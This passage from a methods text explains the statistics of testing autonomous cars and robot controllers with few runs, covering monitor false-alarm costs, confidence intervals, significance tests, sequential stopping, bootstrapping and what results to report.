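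Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops the robot and resets the task. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures the monitor catches, $S$ the running time saved by stopping a failed run early, and $F$ the full cost of a false alarm, including the new attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{F}.$$

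For a monitor that reacts when the arm stops making progress, $p$ = 0.137 and $d$ = 0.879. If a reset is weighted as heavily as ten typical successful runs, $S$ is about 0.09 resets and $F$ about 1.24, so the monitor breaks even if it raises false alarms in 1.0% of successful runs. It raised them in 7.25%, which made it worse than having no monitor. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need to keep false alarms to at most 3.3% of successful runs to break even.

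Using the script instead of a reset cut the extra penalty from the monitors' alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but none of the monitors clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests.

These limits are far stricter than the 999 needless stops per prevented collision in the earlier driving example, because every failure in the robot study was a timeout. Stopping an attempt early when it would time out anyway saves a few seconds of robot time, whereas braking a car may prevent an injury. A car can therefore have many more false alarms under the same formula, as long as the stops themselves are safe.

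## What fifteen runs per scenario can show

Replay can show what happened in each of 15 runs, but another 15 runs of the same scenario would probably turn out differently. A controller that collides in 5% of runs has a 46% chance of having no collisions in 15 runs, a 37% chance of having one and a 17% chance of having more. In the ninety-run study, the nominal, congested and conflicting-traffic scenarios had zero, one and two collisions, so all three results could easily come from the same underlying collision rate.

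### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval shows which underlying rates fit a count reasonably well. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, comes directly from the binomial distribution. If $x$ of $n$ runs contain a collision, its 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

At the lower limit, testers would see $x$ or more collisions 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit they would see $x$ or fewer 2.5% of the time. With no collisions in 15 runs, the lower limit is zero and the second equation becomes $(1-p_U)^{15} = 0.025$, which gives an upper limit of 21.8%. The zero-failure bound for the same runs was lower, at 18.1%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

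The Wilson interval uses a normal curve instead of the binomial distribution, and works out the curve's width separately for each candidate rate. With $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The usual textbook interval is simpler, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Here are all three for the counts that Srinivasan and colleagues reported.

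| Count | Where it occurred | Exact | Wilson | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | Collisions: nominal | 0% to 22% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 15 | Collisions: congested, ghost obstacle, pedestrian. Flags: nominal | 0.2% to 32% | 1% to 30% | −6% to 19% |
| 2 of 15 | Collisions: conflicting traffic | 2% to 40% | 4% to 38% | −4% to 31% |
| 3 of 15 | Collisions: spoofing. Flags: congested | 4% to 48% | 7% to 45% | −0.2% to 40% |
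| 4 of 15 | Flags: pedestrian | 8% to 55% | 11% to 52% | 4% to 49% |
| 5 of 15 | Flags: conflicting traffic | 12% to 62% | 15% to 58% | 9% to 57% |
| 9 of 15 | Flags: spoofing | 32% to 84% | 36% to 80% | 35% to 85% |
| 13 of 15 | Flags: ghost obstacle | 60% to 98% | 62% to 96% | 69% to 104% |

Three collisions in 15 spoofing runs are therefore consistent with a true collision rate as low as one run in 20 or as high as almost one in two.

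### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook interval can include impossible rates, such as −6% and 104%, but it is worst when there are no collisions. It then shrinks to a single point at zero, implying that the car can never collide. If the true collision rate is 5%, 46% of 15-run tests have no collisions, and the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 54% of the time. The exact interval contains it 99.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.4%.

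More runs don't always make the textbook interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often that interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 runs, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

This mistake still appears in print. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect faulty commands, such as one that makes a car skip a required checkpoint. Several monitors detected none of these faults in 108 simulated drives, and the results table gives their detection rate as 0.00 ± 0.00, although the exact interval runs from 0% to 3.4%. The error is harmless here because these monitors were not designed to detect such faults, but the same notation would be badly misleading for collisions.

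For 40 runs or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with a standard prior. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than necessary. But they show that both recommended intervals can do poorly when the true rate is close to zero, as collision rates should be.

If a car collides in 1.1% of runs, for instance, the Wilson interval for 15 runs contains that rate only 85% of the time, because a single collision raises the lower limit to 1.2%. This error at least makes the car look more dangerous than it is, whereas the Jeffreys interval errs by making it look safer. The Jeffreys upper limit for zero collisions in 15 runs is 15.2%. A modified version by Brown and colleagues raises it to 21.8%, the same as the exact limit. The exact interval is therefore the safest choice for collisions, and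 its extra width is a minor drawback.

### Comparing two scenarios

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of collisions as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them so unevenly. The nominal and spoofing scenarios had three collisions in 30 runs, all of them under spoofing. If every run was equally likely to be one of the three, the chance that all three fall among the 15 spoofing runs is

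$$\frac{15 \cdot 14 \cdot 13}{30 \cdot 29 \cdot 28} = 0.112.$$

The opposite split would be just as unlikely, so the p-value is twice that, or 0.22. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If one set of 15 runs has no collisions, the other needs at least five for the difference to be significant ($p$ = 0.04), because four give $p$ = 0.10.

Therefore, no two scenarios in the study differ significantly in collision counts. The argument for fixing spoofing before ghost obstacles is based on three collisions with spoofing and one with ghost obstacles, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time ($p$ = 0.60).

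The flag counts are much more informative. The monitor flagged 13 runs with a ghost obstacle and one in the nominal scenario ($p$ ≈ 0.00002). Fifteen runs per scenario are enough to show that ghost obstacles trigger the monitor, but not whether they trigger it more often than spoofing does (13 against 9, $p$ = 0.21).

Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking by eye for overlap is too strict a test. The exact intervals for flags under conflicting traffic (12% to 62%) and ghost obstacles (60% to 98%) overlap slightly, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.008.

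A large p-value doesn't show that two rates are equal either. Suppose the true collision rates are 6.7% and 20%. With 15 runs each, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only about 7% of the time. To find it 80% of the time (a power of 80%), testers need roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 100$$

runs per scenario, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the two rates. Fisher's test is a little stricter than this formula assumes and needs about 115. Smaller differences are far more expensive. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts the number needed to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70% at about 356 trials per controller.

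### Fifteen pairs of scenarios

Six scenarios form 15 pairs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the p-value threshold for each pair to 0.0033. Five of the 15 flag comparisons have a p-value below 0.05, and three of those are also below 0.0033. All three compare ghost obstacles with another scenario (nominal, congested or pedestrian).

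False alarms are a much smaller worry for collisions. If two scenarios both have a true collision rate of 5%, Fisher's test on 15 runs of each will falsely show a difference less than once in 1,000 tests, because it requires a split such as zero collisions against five. Testers are far more likely to miss a real difference.

### Recovery rates

Recovery rates are even less certain than collision rates, because they are estimated only from runs in which a real danger occurred. Controller A's brake averted two of four dangers, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 93%. Controller B's brake averted one of one, which is consistent with any true success rate above 2.5%.

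The number of dangers in a test also varies by chance. If one run in ten contains a danger, a test of 15 runs has a 21% chance of containing none, in which case the testers learn nothing about recovery.

### Clearance time

Clearance time gives a measurement for every completed run instead of a yes or no, so it carries more information. If 15 times are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for their mean is

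$$\bar t \pm 2.145 \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{15}} = \bar t \pm 0.55\,s.$$

With a mean of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 6, the interval for the mean runs from 14.7 to 21.3 seconds. A standard deviation bar would run from 12 to 24 seconds. It shows how much individual crossings vary, so its length stays about the same however many runs there are. The interval for the mean shrinks with more runs, to about ±1.5 seconds with 60.

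The overlap of such bars, which Srinivasan and colleagues use, therefore doesn't show whether two scenarios differ. Suppose a second scenario has a mean of 24 seconds and the same standard deviation. The two bars overlap by half their length, but a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

If only nine of the 15 spoofing runs have a clearance time, the interval widens to ±0.77 standard deviations and still leaves out the failed runs.

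Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, tested robot arms that move objects from one bin to another and plotted the share of operations completed by each point in time. The curve includes every run. An operation counts as never completed if the arm drops the object for good, and as censored if time runs out. For a car, a collision would count as a crossing that is never completed.

He then compared whole curves with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between them. With 25 and 30 runs per controller and object, it distinguished two pairs of controllers that tests of the success rate at a fixed time did not, but it could not distinguish the closest pair. Arkhangelskiy estimates that this takes roughly 30 times fewer runs, but the estimate compares detecting a difference anywhere in the curve with detecting a five-point difference in success rates, and each run contained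 many operations. The test also doesn't show which controller is better, only that they behave differently. For example, one controller ranked third on average time but first on how often it beat a human operator's time.

### What pooling ninety runs assumes

Across all six scenarios, there were eight collisions in 90 runs, or 8.9%, with an exact interval from 3.9% to 16.8%. This interval is much narrower than the one for any single scenario, but it applies to the study's mix of scenarios, not to ordinary traffic.

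*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) divides test cases into normal ones, critical ones that push a car to its limits, and accidental ones that go beyond the conditions it was built for. It argues that an overall risk figure for a mixture of these is meaningful only if the mixture represents real driving. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a robot study, pools results across tasks and acknowledges that this treats the tasks as exchangeable.

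Reweighting the scenarios doesn't make the estimate reliable, because the collision rate in ordinary driving is still practically unknown after fifteen nominal runs. The earlier figure of 0.87% assumed no collisions in nominal crossings, but the exact interval for that rate reaches 21.8%, which alone could add almost 20 percentage points to the estimate.

For a claim about intersections in general, the relevant sample size is closer to six than to 90. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. The relevant count is the number of objects tested, not the number of trials with each one.

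### Repeating the same situation

Repeated runs add less information when they resemble each other. Suppose a car always collides in 20% of traffic situations and never in the rest. Running it once in each of fifteen situations gives an estimate of its collision rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Running it three times in each of five situations gives a standard error of 18 points, the same as running it once in each, because every repeat has the same outcome.

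Repeated runs add information when the controller is nondeterministic, and they are the right way to find out how dangerous one particular situation is. For estimating an overall rate, new situations are at least as informative as repeats, and usually more so. Srinivasan and colleagues sensibly varied the traffic patterns and timing between runs.

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size. If $n$ runs fall into groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

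$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Tsai and Hariri's 108 drives per method came from three random seeds and three road layouts, or nine combinations with 12 drives each. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, they would be worth about 34 independent drives, and the interval around the 44% success rate without a monitor would widen from ±9 points to about ±17. The improvement to 73% with the new monitor would probably survive this, but a gain of ten points would not.

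### The uncertainty of a composite score

No simple formula gives a confidence interval for a score with gates and weights, so researchers usually estimate one by bootstrapping. They draw 15 runs at random from the 15 they have, allowing repeats, compute the score, and do this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) describes 1,000 such draws from ten independent runs and reports that the result closely matched an ordinary interval.

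Testers have to draw whole runs, not moments within a run. Arkhangelskiy warns that drawing single operations makes the interval too narrow, because operations in the same run share a starting layout and visual conditions. For a score over six scenarios, testers should draw 15 runs from each scenario separately to keep the mix of scenarios fixed.

For the score with a collision gate inside each run, the bootstrap gives these intervals:

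| | Score | Bootstrap 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A (two collisions) | 0.84 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| Controller B (no collisions) | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 |

B's interval is narrower partly because it leaves out the risk of a collision. The bootstrap resamples only the observed runs, and none of B's runs contained a collision. At a collision rate of 21.8%, the upper limit for zero collisions in 15 runs, B's expected score would be about 0.38, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

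The failure is much worse for expected cost, where a collision dominates the total. B's average cost was 31.2 seconds per run, with a bootstrap interval of 24 to 38 seconds. If a collision counts as 10,000 seconds, a collision rate of 21.8% would add nearly 2,200 seconds per run, so the bootstrap interval is useless for deciding whether to put the car on a road.

The simplest fix is to recompute the score or cost with the collision rate at its exact upper limit and publish both results. A Bayesian model can also assign some probability to collisions that haven't happened yet. But with the uniform prior used in *Memory Without Curation*, 15 runs without a collision give an average collision rate of 1 in 17, or 5.9%, which adds 588 seconds to B's expected cost, almost all of it because of the prior.

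### Run counts in recent studies

Fifteen runs is normal by current standards. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests. He names one exception outside that group, a study that evaluated large robot models with 50 to 200 runs per condition.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which language models set up training tasks for robots, used ten trials per method and task but published a Wilson interval for every possible number of successes. By that interval, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, also used ten runs per task and notes that the interval for a single task is about ±30 points near a success rate of 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions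 about single tasks, which narrows the interval to about ±10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also recommends about 100 real trials for each reported rate.

Fewer runs can be enough if each one contains a lot of data. In *LIDSA*, Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026) used a language model to direct all the traffic at a simulated intersection, with only three runs per condition. Each run simulated an hour of traffic, in which up to 1,800 vehicles completed their trips. They left the standard deviations out of the main tables because these were below 5% of the mean for the primary measures.

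With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a mean is ±2.5 standard deviations, which here is at most ±12% of the mean. In medium traffic, the language model reduced the average delay to 22.2 seconds per vehicle, compared with 72.9 for the next-best method. Three runs are enough to establish a difference that large. In heavy traffic, the figures were 261.7 and 264.1 seconds, a gap of under 1% that could easily be due to chance.

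### Pairing runs

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by putting both controllers into the same situations, with the same random seeds. The exact McNemar test then uses only the situations in which one controller collides and the other doesn't. If the controllers are equally safe, each of these situations is equally likely to favour either one, so if there are six and all favour the same controller, the p-value is $2 \cdot 0.5^6 = 0.03$.

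If the controllers have the same collision rates of 6.7% and 20%, and the better one never collides in a situation where the worse one gets through, their outcomes differ in 13.3% of situations, always in favour of the better one. Testers then need 58 situations, or 116 runs in total, for an 80% chance of seeing at least six such differences. Two unpaired groups would need about 230 runs in total.

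This is the best case. If a shared seed doesn't affect who collides, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, and heavy traffic limits pairing just as it limits replay. Even with pairing, small differences take many runs to detect. Arkhangelskiy estimates that a paired test of a five-point difference in success rates needs 600 to 1,500 pairs.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

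If 15 runs give a promising but inconclusive result, adding 15 more and repeating an ordinary test is a mistake, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. Five tests at the 5% level, evenly spaced as the runs accumulate, raise the overall risk of a false alarm to about 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for success-or-failure data that testers can apply after every trial, up to a maximum set in advance. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

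Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence $X$ that the new controller is better. It starts at 1, and after each pair of runs with scores $r_1$ (new) and $r_0$ (old) it becomes

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right),$$

where $\xi$ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the test reacts. If the new controller is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers can therefore stop as soon as it does. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the old controller collides multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and eight such pairs without a setback take it to 25.6. The actual test adjusts $\xi$ as results come in.

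In tests on existing robot data, graded scores often settled a comparison in far fewer runs than scoring each run as a success or failure. For a simulated task of putting away fruit, the comparison took ten runs per controller instead of 40. Across five tasks on real robots, a fixed plan took 500 runs in total, the earlier sequential test took 376, and graded scores took 286. One of the five comparisons remained undecided after all 50 runs per controller.

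A car's graded score could be its smallest distance to another road user, or its speed on impact. This would make comparisons faster but change what the testers compare. A controller that keeps a larger distance on average may still collide more often, so average distance can't replace the collision count.

With several controllers, testers can also choose which one to run next. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) divides the allowed risk of error among all pairs of controllers, and when one pair is settled, passes its share to the others. Simulator results can help set the initial division, and a bad simulator makes the test slower but no less valid. The method needed up to 50% fewer runs on real robots than other methods with similar guarantees.

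All these guarantees assume independent runs from the same mix of situations. Testers who stop early after a batch of easy crossings lose them.

### Borrowing strength between scenarios

A hierarchical model assumes that the scenarios differ but have something in common, and moves each estimate towards the average. One simple version is

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{x_i + M\bar p}{15 + M},$$

where $x_i$ is the number of collisions in scenario $i$, $\bar p$ the average rate and $M$ the number of runs that the average is worth. With $M$ = 30, the estimate for spoofing falls from 20% to 12.6%, and the one for the nominal scenario rises from 0% to 5.9%.

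The spread of the observed rates helps to choose $M$. The six collision rates have a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 7.3 if every scenario had the same true rate of 8.9%. The collision counts therefore give no evidence that the scenarios differ, and a model that used only these counts would move all six estimates almost to 8.9%. The flag rates have a standard deviation of 29 points, where chance would produce 13, so their estimates should stay much closer to the observed rates.

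An engineer has good reason to expect fewer collisions in light traffic than under attack, regardless of these counts. The model can include that knowledge, for instance by using separate averages for runs with and without an attack. The estimates then depend partly on the engineer's expectations, so testers should publish the unadjusted counts next to them.

### Staging rare events

When collisions are rare, testers learn little from most ordinary runs. They can instead inject each type of fault in a fixed number of runs, at the moments when a fault matters most. Tsai and Hariri, for instance, triggered faults near checkpoints, at the edges of restricted areas and when the car's remaining budget was tight. Testers then have to multiply the collision rate for each fault type by how often that fault occurs in real use.

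Staging a rare hazard can require far fewer runs than waiting for it to occur. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range in 1% of crossings, the car hits the pedestrian in 20% of those, and it never collides otherwise. The overall collision rate is then 0.2%. Testers need about 12,500 ordinary crossings to estimate that rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value. If they stage the pedestrian every time, 100 runs give the same relative precision.

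Importance sampling generalizes this. Testers sample dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then weight each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. They can also save a run at each near miss and restart it many times with small random changes. If one run in 20 leads to a near miss and one restart in 50 ends in a collision, the collision rate is one in 1,000 runs.

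Both methods depend on accurate real-world frequencies. If pedestrians step out in 2% of crossings, the estimate in the example is half the true rate. If the car also collides in 0.2% of the crossings without a pedestrian, the estimate is again half the true rate, and 100 staged runs would never reveal the error.

A dangerous test scenario should also be one the car can escape. Li, Sifakis and colleagues build their critical cases so that a safe response always exists, given how fast the car can brake and accelerate. A collision then points to a fault in the driving program. They don't claim that these cases are representative, so a failure rate from them can't be used as an estimate of the collision rate on the road.

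Staging usually means simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine many simulated runs with a few real ones and still get a valid interval for real performance. This approach is promising for cars, but a few real runs are unlikely to include the rare collisions that testers would need to check the simulator against.

### What to report

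*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets a minimum of several independent trials and a 95% confidence interval for each effect. For dependability tests, readers also need the counts behind every rate, what varied between runs, and which runs are missing from each average. *Physical AI* adds that changing how often the controller acts creates a different system, so the report should also state the time between control actions.

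A list of individual runs is better still, because readers can use it to calculate figures the testers left out. For the ninety-run study, such a list would show how many of the eight collisions happened in flagged runs.

The last column of this table applies the minimum to the study's 15 spoofing runs.

| Item | What to state | Spoofing scenario |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software version, time between decisions | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B, 100 ms of simulated time |
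| Runs | Number, what varied, rule for stopping | 15, with varied traffic patterns and timing; stopping rule not stated |
| Flags | Runs with at least one, exact interval | 9 of 15 (32% to 84%) |
| Collisions | Runs with at least one, exact interval, severity | 3 of 15 (4% to 48%); severity not reported |
| Gridlock | Runs that timed out, exact interval | 3 of 15 (4% to 48%) |
| Clearance time | Share cleared within a fixed time; mean, its interval and the number of runs behind it | Plotted mean and standard deviation; number of completed runs not stated |
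| Comfort | Limits, sampling interval, runs with a violation | No counts |
| Recovery | Dangers averted out of real dangers, needless and induced events | Unknown, as there were no runs with the brake off |
| Comparisons | How many, which test, whether planned in advance | No tests reported |
| Composite score | Formula, interval, result at the upper collision limit | None used |
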